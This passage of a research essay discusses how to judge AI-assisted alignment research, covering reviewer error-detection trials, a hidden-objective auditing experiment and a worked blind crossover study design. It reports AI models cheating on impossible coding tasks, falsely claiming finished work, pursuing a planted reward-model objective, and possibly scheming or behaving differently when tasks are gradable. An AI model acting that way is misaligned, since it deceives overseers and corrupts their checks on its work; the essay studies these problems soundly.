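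Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need an expert. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. The published human groupings scored better than the agent's average run on all five tasks tested, though only narrowly on two. The agent's best runs sometimes beat the human groupings. The test checks only whether the right heads are grouped together, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the description of what they do is right.

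### The case against relying on expert approval

Bowkis and colleagues argue that these problems could persist even if reviewers had enough time and access to the code, because a whole field can share a mistaken judgement. Their example is the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and it took experiments and a new theory to change their minds.

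Combining evidence that shares assumptions is a particular concern in alignment. Suppose ten papers each find signs that a new model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten fail. A blind panel that scores each paper separately could mark every one fairly and still miss the shared flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this worse, partly because training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that a human researcher never would. They imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer might never think to check the file names.

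Suppose AI-assisted writeups contain two serious flaws each and unassisted ones contain one, and that reviewers notice 30% of ordinary flaws but only 15% of those AI leaves behind. Blinded reviewers would then find an average of 0.3 flaws per writeup in both groups and score them equally, although the assisted writeups have twice as many.

Having a person involved may help less than it seems. The researcher using the AI probably has much the same training as the reviewers, so they will tend to catch the mistakes the panel would have caught anyway and miss the ones the panel would also miss.

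How much of this already happens is uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes misrepresent their work when a task is hard. But the developers caught these cases, so the cases aren't evidence that the errors hide where reviewers don't look. The 51 problems that Bai's experts missed are better evidence that reviewers miss a lot, though human projects had such problems too.

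### Whether judgement can be tested and improved

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer (2025) responds to the worry that an AI trained by people who can't do the research will only repeat their mistakes. He proposes grading how agents reach their conclusions, for example whether they identify the important uncertainties and change their minds sensibly when they see new evidence. Graders would work on questions where they have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. This would reward good reasoning, which could lead the agents to conclusions the graders hadn't reached.

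Clymer also suggests that developers test whether this works by keeping everything written after 2020 out of an agent's training, then seeing whether the agent rediscovers what researchers found later, including results in alignment.

Some replies to his post are hard to answer. One commenter points out that by "slop" the critics mean work that is subtly wrong and hard to tell from good work. Clymer responds that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes will find them, insofar as people can identify such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can. Another commenter argues that an AI may be able to tell exercises that people know how to grade from original research, and behave differently on each, unless developers restrict its knowledge so severely that it becomes less useful. Clymer accepts that his method fails if the model is already deceiving its developers.

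Carlsmith argues that researchers already evaluate their own work, so anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must believe that people can recognise good alignment research. He adds that the immediate goal is only to judge work from AIs at the level of the best human researchers, which should be easier than judging a superintelligence's work. He suggests using AI to run many experiments on which ways of checking research catch errors. Most industries that want to automate skilled work also need ways to evaluate it, so he expects a lot of money and effort to go into the problem.

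The main disagreement is about whether success on tasks with known answers carries over to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues think that it may not, and that nobody can measure this directly without being able to judge the harder task. They still want much the same tests as Clymer. They suggest using recently completed research that a model hasn't seen, or problems that a non-specialist finds hard to judge but a specialist finds easy, so that the specialist can supply the answer. Such tests can show that experts are unreliable on easier questions, but they can't prove that experts are reliable on the hardest ones.

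### Finding a planted objective

For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created an interpretability problem with a known answer. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model's behavior included odd, unrequested habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained.

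Three of the teams worked out the hidden objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. This fits the evidence that reviewers miss a lot when they see only a finished paper.

Marks and colleagues had planted the objective in the model, so they could check the teams' answers without a panel to score the reports. Giving such a model to teams with and without AI help could show whether AI helps researchers find the truth. But the experiment had one model and four teams, and the teams knew they were looking for something wrong. Researchers studying an ordinary model don't know whether there is anything to find, and a planted objective may leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident.

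### Planting errors in papers

Planted errors test reviewers more directly. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They had added nine major and five minor errors to each paper's methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. More than 60% of the reviewers who didn't reject the paper missed even biased randomisation, the error reviewers caught most often.

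Other medical trials had similar results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites one in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In a 1998 trial, 221 reviewers commented on an average of two planted weaknesses, whether or not they knew who had written the paper. Blinding can remove bias, but there's little reason to expect it to help reviewers notice more errors.

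Training doesn't help much either. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and the training had only small effects. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of peer reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. These results are evidence against the idea that a short course could fix expert judgement, though a few hours of instruction is a weak test of whether judgement can improve at all.

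Better tools seem more promising. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment with AI-generated research. They generated a paper about a project in which an AI system had built a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, then inserted claims that misrepresented the code or logs. Eight people each had an hour to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, while the other four also had the full research records and an AI agent that could search them.

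| Average per person | Paper and code | Also records and AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

At most one of the four people without the agent found any planted error. The result is striking, but it comes from eight people and one paper, and the team was testing its own tool. The planted errors also contradicted the records, and an agent with access to those records should be good at finding such mistakes. An error of interpretation, such as reading too much into a steering experiment, wouldn't show up as a mismatch with the records. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study of 72 student projects in which AI reviewers reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context.

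Even AI reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions, such as removing the statement that a paper reports every measure and exclusion. The equivalent in interpretability would be to delete the comparison with random features from a steering experiment. Each remaining sentence would be true, so the reviewer would have to notice that the comparison was missing.

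Litvak didn't measure false alarms, even though a reviewer can find more planted errors by complaining about everything. The system that found 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and many of the other comments may have been wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a better design, in which reviewers get one clean copy of each paper and three copies with a few errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. Complaints about the clean copy suggest how often a reviewer raises false alarms, and having few errors per copy makes the papers more realistic.

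### A proposal to test safety researchers

None of these trials tested alignment researchers on alignment research. In 2025, a safety researcher proposed a trial in which investigators would give AI safety researchers faulty research outputs, or a faulty model to work with, without telling them about the flaws, and record whether they noticed. The proposer reasoned that if researchers miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch complex ones, even from an AI that isn't trying to deceive them.

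The proposer has since concluded that the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. Early feedback was mainly that the question was worth testing, with less support for this experiment. The proposer has largely stopped working on it and suggested that it might make sense to skip the experiment, assume researchers are bad at spotting flaws, and work on remedies.

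Choosing the flaws is probably one of the harder parts. Litvak's first set was so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them, and it took several attempts to make them subtle enough. Investigators can also plant only flaws they can think of, while Bowkis and colleagues worry most about flaws that wouldn't occur to anyone. A panel that caught every planted flaw might therefore still miss the errors that matter most. But if it missed most of the planted flaws, which are an easier test, there would be little reason to trust its verdict that assisted work is as sound as unassisted work.

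## A worked design for a blind comparison in alignment research

The study in this section is an illustration that nobody has run, and a real team would change many of the numbers after a pilot. It tests whether alignment researchers write better research proposals when they can use AI. Twenty-four researchers each write proposals in response to six set questions, three with AI and three without, assigned at random. Another 24 experts score the resulting 144 proposals without knowing which were written with AI.

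Proposals are a practical place to start because they take hours rather than months to write, and no benchmark can score them. But this study can't show whether the proposed experiments would work. In the Stanford study, the AI-generated ideas lost their lead over the human ones once people carried them out, and the same could happen here.

### Choosing the questions

The investigators write twelve questions that alignment researchers could face. One might describe a model that answers a factual question correctly and then changes its answer under pressure, and ask for an experiment to test whether it still holds the right belief. Another might ask how to tell whether a feature represents illness or just the way doctors write. Because the investigators choose the questions, participants can't hold back topics they would rather not tackle without AI, as many of METR's developers did.

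Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended asking domain experts and decision-makers, before launch, how well the tasks represent real work. Researchers should also use those conversations to decide how large a gain would matter. The target here is a gain of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The main score will be the average of three criteria, so this is roughly equivalent to reviewers rating one criterion one point higher on nine proposals in ten. For comparison, student teams in the experiment by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues gained 0.18 points from a week of revision.

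The interviewed experts also suggested piloting tasks with AI agents, which can expose ambiguous wording with little effort. One of them warned that people often fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI now from how well they will perform after a few years of practice. This study addresses only current performance.

### Two weeks of writing

The investigators first match researchers to questions near their speciality, so that each researcher has six questions and each question has twelve researchers. A computer then assigns AI access so that each researcher has AI for three questions and each question gets six assisted and six unassisted answers. Researchers learn the question and whether they can use AI only when a session opens, so they can't swap tasks or decline unpleasant ones in advance.

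Each session lasts four hours, with or without AI, so any benefit from AI should appear in the quality of the proposal. Measuring time instead would be awkward, because some of METR's developers found it hard to report how long a task took when they worked on something else while their agents ran. In this study, people work on one question at a time, and the investigators cut off the model when the session ends so that no agent runs overnight. A model can read many papers while a person reads two, so a short limit probably favours AI, and a two-week limit might let the unassisted researchers catch up.

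The researchers write three proposals in one week and three in the next. Half of the researchers use AI in the first week, and the other half use it in the second. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial, because each patient gets both treatments in a random order. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) extend the main reporting standard for medical trials to this design in *CONSORT 2010 statement*. They describe its characteristic problem as carry-over, where the effect of the first treatment persists into the second period.

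Drug trials prevent carry-over by leaving a gap until the drug has worn off, but a gap won't make researchers forget a useful technique. Someone whose AI assistant suggests comparing a feature with random ones in the first week will do it unprompted in the second. Suppose AI raises scores by 0.3 points, and the half of the participants who have it first keep 0.1 of that when they lose it. They will show a gain of 0.2 and the other half a gain of 0.3, so the study will report 0.25. Giving each person questions on different topics in the two weeks should keep carry-over small, since a technique learned for one topic is less useful for another. The design would be a poor choice for testing a course in research methods, which is supposed to have a lasting effect.

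Dwan and colleagues advise against testing for carry-over and then analysing only the first week if the test finds any, because letting one test choose the next analysis gives biased answers. The investigators should instead explain in advance why they expect carry-over to be small, and publish the scores separately for each week and each order. Tiredness and practice with the format also change scores from week to week, but these shouldn't bias the comparison because equal numbers of people follow each order.

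In the assisted sessions, everyone uses the same fixed version of one model, through an account that records every prompt and reply. In the unassisted sessions, they have databases of papers and a search engine with its AI summaries switched off, on a laptop that blocks chatbots and records which sites they visit. The conference and biology trials showed that a ban without technical controls doesn't stop people from using AI.

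The logs also record how people in the AI condition used the model. If most of them only asked it to tidy their sentences, finding no difference would be little evidence about AI as a source of ideas. But the main analysis has to keep every proposal in its randomly assigned condition, including those by people who never opened the model. Dropping those proposals would leave only the keen users, who may be better researchers anyway.

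### From proposals to scores

Everyone fills in the same template: the claim to test, the method, the result that would count against the claim, the main alternative explanation, the baselines, the weeks and computing needed, and up to five references. Proposals must be 600 to 900 words long. The study tests whether AI improves the proposals researchers actually hand over, so nobody rewrites them in a common style, even though this weakens the blind.

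Each of the 24 reviewers takes two questions in their speciality and reads all twelve answers to each, in a random order that differs between reviewers. Each answer therefore gets four reviews. A harsh reviewer marks down six assisted and six unassisted answers to the same question, so the harshness cancels out. The student experiment by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues lacked this safeguard.

One disadvantage of this arrangement is that a reviewer who reads twelve answers side by side may notice that several share an idea and suspect that a model suggested it. Such clusters would be harder to see if each reviewer read four answers to each of six questions, but few people are expert in six topics, and it seems better to have reviewers who know the subject. The investigators don't tell reviewers how many proposals are assisted, and ask them to judge novelty against published work, not against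 the other proposals.

For each question, the investigators add a thirteenth proposal in two versions, one sound and one with a single serious flaw, such as lacking the control needed to distinguish the claim from its main rival explanation. Each version goes to two of the question's four reviewers, and every reviewer gets one flawed and one sound version overall. The investigators exclude these proposals from the main comparison. Reviewers have 24 chances in total to catch a flaw, enough for only a rough estimate of the rate at which they catch flaws. If they caught eight, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 55%.

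For each proposal, reviewers write their reasons and then score importance, soundness, novelty and clarity from 1 to 5, using anchors based on content. They don't discuss the proposals. Once a reviewer has submitted scores for all 26, the software locks the scores, shows each proposal again and asks for the first time whether the researcher had access to AI. The reviewer must answer yes or no and say how confident they are. A separate question asks whether they recognised the author.

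### A model of the scores

A simple statistical model separates the effect of AI from everything else that moves a score:

score = average + effect of assistance + question + researcher + reviewer + error

In symbols, this is

y = μ + βa + q + p + r + e

The table explains each term. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and these variances are guesses that a pilot should replace.

| Term | Meaning | Assumed size |
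|---|---|---|
| μ | Average score of an unassisted proposal | 3.0 |
| βa | a is 1 if the researcher had AI and 0 if not, so β is the gain from AI | β = 0.3 |
| q | How much higher or lower answers to this question score than average | Variance 0.05 |
| p | How much better or worse this researcher's proposals are than average | Variance 0.10 |
| r | How generous or harsh this reviewer is | Variance 0.25 |
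| e | Everything else | Variance 0.10 for the proposal and 0.50 for the individual review |

The error has two parts because chance affects both the proposal and each review. If the researcher had a bad morning, all four reviewers see a weaker proposal, whereas one reviewer's misreading of a paragraph affects only that review.

For example, suppose a strong researcher (+0.3) uses AI (+0.3) on a question that tends to get weak answers (−0.2), and a generous reviewer (+0.5) misses the point of the experiment (−0.9). The score is 3.0 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 3.0, which might be the average of a 3 for importance, a 4 for soundness and a 2 for novelty. We can't identify the 0.3 from AI in a single score, but the model can estimate it because every researcher, question and reviewer appears in both conditions.

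The model includes question as a random effect, which means that it treats the twelve questions as a sample from the many that the investigators could have asked. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that only such a model supports conclusions about other questions. Without the random effect, the study could show that AI helps with these twelve questions, but not that it helps alignment researchers more generally.

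### How many proposals

The simplest calculation ignores the crossover and imagines two separate groups of researchers who write one proposal each. The usual formula for the number of writeups in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting the difference if it is real. In the table above, the writeup variances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 0.25, and the review variances are 0.25 and 0.50, which add up to 0.75. Averaging m reviews of each writeup reduces only the review variance, so the total variance is 0.25 + 0.75/m. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points requires an n of about 174 times that total.

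| Reviews per writeup | Variance | Writeups per group | Total reviews | Reviews at $25 each | Reviews plus $600 per writeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 175 | 350 | $8,750 | $218,750 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 110 | 440 | $11,000 | $143,000 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 77 | 616 | $15,400 | $107,800 |

One review per proposal needs the smallest review budget, but four reviews per proposal costs half as much once the cost of writing the proposals is included. Writing a proposal takes four hours of a researcher's time, which costs $600 at the $150 an hour assumed in the study of alignment failures. Reviewers' time is much cheaper than writers' time here, so it is worth learning as much as possible from each proposal.

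Reviewing may account for even more of the variance than the three quarters assumed here. In the Stanford idea study, Si and colleagues report that single overall scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 on a ten-point scale, which fell to about 1.25 when they averaged the two or three reviews of each idea. If all the ideas had been equally good, averaging alone would have brought it down to about 1.2, so nearly all the spread came from disagreement between reviewers. With data like that, extra reviews would help even more.

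The size of the difference the trial is designed to detect matters more than any of this. Halving it to 0.15 points would require four times as many proposals. Few alignment trials could collect that many, so a small benefit from AI would probably go undetected.

### What the crossover changes

Two separate groups would need 154 alignment researchers, even with four reviews each. Recruiting that many for a half-day trial seems unrealistic, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited 28.

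The crossover compares each person with themselves, which removes the variance between researchers. This design also removes the variance between questions and between reviewers. The remaining variance is 0.10 from the proposal and 0.50/4 from the reviews, or 0.225 in total, compared with 0.4375 before. The required sample shrinks in the same proportion as the variance (*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, 2015), so about 40 proposals per condition would be enough instead of 77. Twenty people could write all 80 proposals in four sessions each.

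That calculation assumes that AI helps everybody equally on every question, which is unlikely. A model may be very useful for finding a standard control and useless for a question about scheming. If so, the average gain depends on which questions the investigators pick. *Power contours* (2019) points out that in crossed designs the number of items limits the power, even with an unlimited number of participants. Suppose that the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. A study with eight questions would then have a standard error of at least 0.3/√8 = 0.106, which limits its power to detect a true gain of 0.3 to about 80%, however many researchers take part.

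This is why the design has twelve questions and 72 proposals per condition. If the gain varies by 0.2 between questions and by 0.2 between researchers, the variance of the estimated gain is

2 × 0.225/72 + 0.2²/12 + 0.2²/24 = 0.011

The standard error is about 0.106, which gives roughly 80% power and a 95% interval of about ±0.21. If the gain is the same everywhere, the power is above 95%. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) provides a sample-size formula for models of this general kind, but simulating the planned study a few thousand times is probably easier and allows for dropouts.

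Dwan and colleagues note that investigators often can't find a good estimate of how much the same person's results vary. In that case, the cautious choice is to plan as if the groups were separate, which overestimates the number of people needed. A compromise is to estimate the variances from the pilot and set the final sample size before anybody sees which proposals used AI.

### What it costs

The 144 proposals get 576 reviews, and the planted items add 48. At the Stanford rate of $25 per review, the reviews cost $15,600. The researchers' time costs $86,400, so the total is about $102,000 before staff and model use.

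The rate of $25 a review may not attract experienced safety researchers, since it came to about $47 an hour with reviews taking 32 minutes. At $150 an hour, a review would cost $80 and the whole panel about $50,000. Each reviewer would also have to spend nearly 14 hours reviewing, which is a lot to ask of people who have their own research.

Full papers cost more to review. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out the ideas, they paid $50 per review, twice as much, because reviewers had to read a paper and its code. A thorough check takes even longer. The experts who examined interpretability projects with a checklist took 2.2 hours each, which would cost about $100 at Stanford's hourly rate.

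Most of the added cost comes from producing the papers. At the rates Stanford paid, the researcher's time on each project came to about $2,660. The 154 papers in the four-review version of the simple design would therefore cost about $410,000, plus computing, which Si and colleagues also reimbursed. It would be more realistic to run the proposal study first and then pay people to carry out a random sample of the proposals from each condition.

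### Registering and reporting the study

Before the first session, the investigators publish their choice of primary outcome, the one result they will use to judge whether AI helped. This is the equally weighted average of the importance, soundness and novelty scores, compared between assisted and unassisted proposals using the model above. Clarity, the origin guesses and the planted-flaw results are secondary outcomes.

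Choosing one outcome in advance matters because the study produces many numbers. If AI had no effect and the investigators tested five independent scores at the 5% level, they would have a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Analysing a trial at five points as the data come in also raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 19% according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. Reviews will arrive in batches, so the investigators should wait for the last one before analysing any of them.

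Public registration lets readers notice when researchers depart from their plan, but it doesn't guarantee that they follow it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a comparison of 102 medical trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that the report of any randomised trial should cover. The list was written for medicine, and some items don't apply here, but most transfer easily.

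| What CONSORT 2025 asks for | What this study would report |
|---|---|
| Registration, protocol and analysis plan | All public before the first session, with analysis code already tested on made-up scores |
| Treatment and comparison, in enough detail to repeat | Model version, settings and tools, the four-hour limit, and what the unassisted researchers could use |
| Assumptions behind the sample size | The 0.3-point target and every variance in the model |
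| Who was blind, and how | Reviewers and data analysts were blind, and the researchers couldn't be |
| Who is in each analysis | All 144 proposals, in the condition that chance assigned |
| What people actually received | AI use in each session, including any in the unassisted ones |
| Changes after the start | Each change, its date and the reason |

Studies of what AI adds to human work often omit these details. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that it is hard to tell from AI developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week.

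The row on blinding needs care because people use "double blind" to mean different things. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* mentions a survey of 200 trials described as double blind, which had blinded 18 different combinations of people. It also warns against using one code for each group, because revealing one assignment then reveals them all. Each proposal should have its own random number, and someone who has no part in the analysis should keep the file that links numbers to conditions.

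CONSORT 2025 doesn't call for a test of blinding, for much the same reason that the 2010 version dropped it. Under the 2025 guideline, investigators who run one anyway should report it fully, with its limitations.

When the four hours are up, the investigators send the reviewers whatever is in the template, even if it is unfinished. If a researcher leaves the study, their finished proposals still count, and the investigators report how many sessions each condition lost. They can then repeat the analysis with every missing proposal scored as 1 to see whether the conclusion changes.

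### Reading four possible results

The numbers below are invented. The last column shows how often reviewers guessed that the researcher had AI assistance, first for assisted proposals and then for unassisted ones.

| Result | Gain on the primary outcome (95% interval) | Gain in clarity | Guessed "had AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain with the blind intact | +0.35 (0.14 to 0.56) | +0.30 | 52% and 47% |
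| A gain with the blind broken | +0.35 (0.14 to 0.56) | +0.30 | 75% and 30% |
| No difference, with a wide interval | +0.05 (−0.30 to 0.40) | +0.10 | 55% and 45% |
| A gain in clarity alone | +0.02 (−0.19 to 0.23) | +0.40 | 60% and 45% |

#### A gain with the blind intact

Reviewers were hardly better than chance at recognising assisted work. Their beliefs about AI could explain the whole gain only if believing that a proposal was assisted raised its score by 0.35/0.05 = 7 points, which is impossible on a five-point scale. It is reasonable to conclude that AI helped these researchers write proposals that experts prefer, given this model and four hours.

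The result is fairly strong evidence that the assisted proposals are better if reviewers caught most of the planted flaws. If they caught few, the assisted proposals might contain more mistakes of a kind the panel doesn't notice. The interval is also wide, and the true gain could be anywhere from a trivial 0.14 to a very useful 0.56.

#### A gain with the blind broken

The gain is still 0.35 points, but reviewers now recognise much of the assisted work. A label effect of 0.35/0.45 = 0.78 points in favour of AI would explain the whole gain. That is larger than most experiments with labels have found, so bias probably doesn't explain all of it. A more believable effect of 0.2 points in favour of AI would account for 0.09 of the gain and leave 0.26. If the panel is instead biased against AI by 0.2 points, the true gain is about 0.44.

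The investigators should report this range without adjusting the estimate for reviewers' guesses, since that adjustment can remove a real benefit. A follow-up study would help more than further analysis of the same scores. A new panel could score the same proposals, with half its members told the true origin of each one. The only cost would be paying for the reviews.

#### No difference, with a wide interval

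The data are compatible with a gain of 0.4, which is larger than the study was designed to detect, and with a loss of 0.3, so it would be a mistake to report this as evidence that AI doesn't help. The student experiment by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues was inconclusive in almost exactly the same way.

The interval could be wider than planned because people dropped out, reviewers disagreed more than expected, or AI helped a lot on some questions and did harm on others. Such variation between questions would be interesting in itself, but with twelve answers to each question the study could only suggest which ones to investigate further. The investigators should also check the logs, because the measured difference will be smaller than the true one if many researchers used a chatbot in the unassisted sessions or hardly used AI in the assisted ones.

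Investigators sometimes respond to a disappointing result by calculating the study's power from its results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says there is no value in doing so, and the confidence interval already contains the useful information.

Showing that AI makes no important difference requires a different test. The investigators would have to declare in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example those under 0.3 points in either direction. The whole interval would then have to lie inside that range. With the planned interval of ±0.21, this would happen only if the estimate fell between −0.09 and +0.09.

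#### A gain in clarity alone

There is no clear effect on the primary outcome, and its interval excludes a gain of 0.3. If the interval had reached 0.4, we could not conclude that only clarity improved. As it stands, AI seems to have helped researchers explain their ideas without making the ideas much better, which fits what the trial of social scientists' manuscripts found.

A gain in clarity may satisfy a research manager who wants clearer documents, but not a laboratory that hopes AI will suggest better research directions. Clarity was a secondary outcome, so the gain should be tested in a second study before anyone relies on it, although chance would be an unlikely explanation if the interval stayed well above zero.

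Clear writing can make a weak experiment easier to approve, particularly in a meeting where people have a few minutes for each proposal, so the comparison should also check for this. If clearer proposals get funded more often without being any sounder, the laboratory will end up running more bad experiments.
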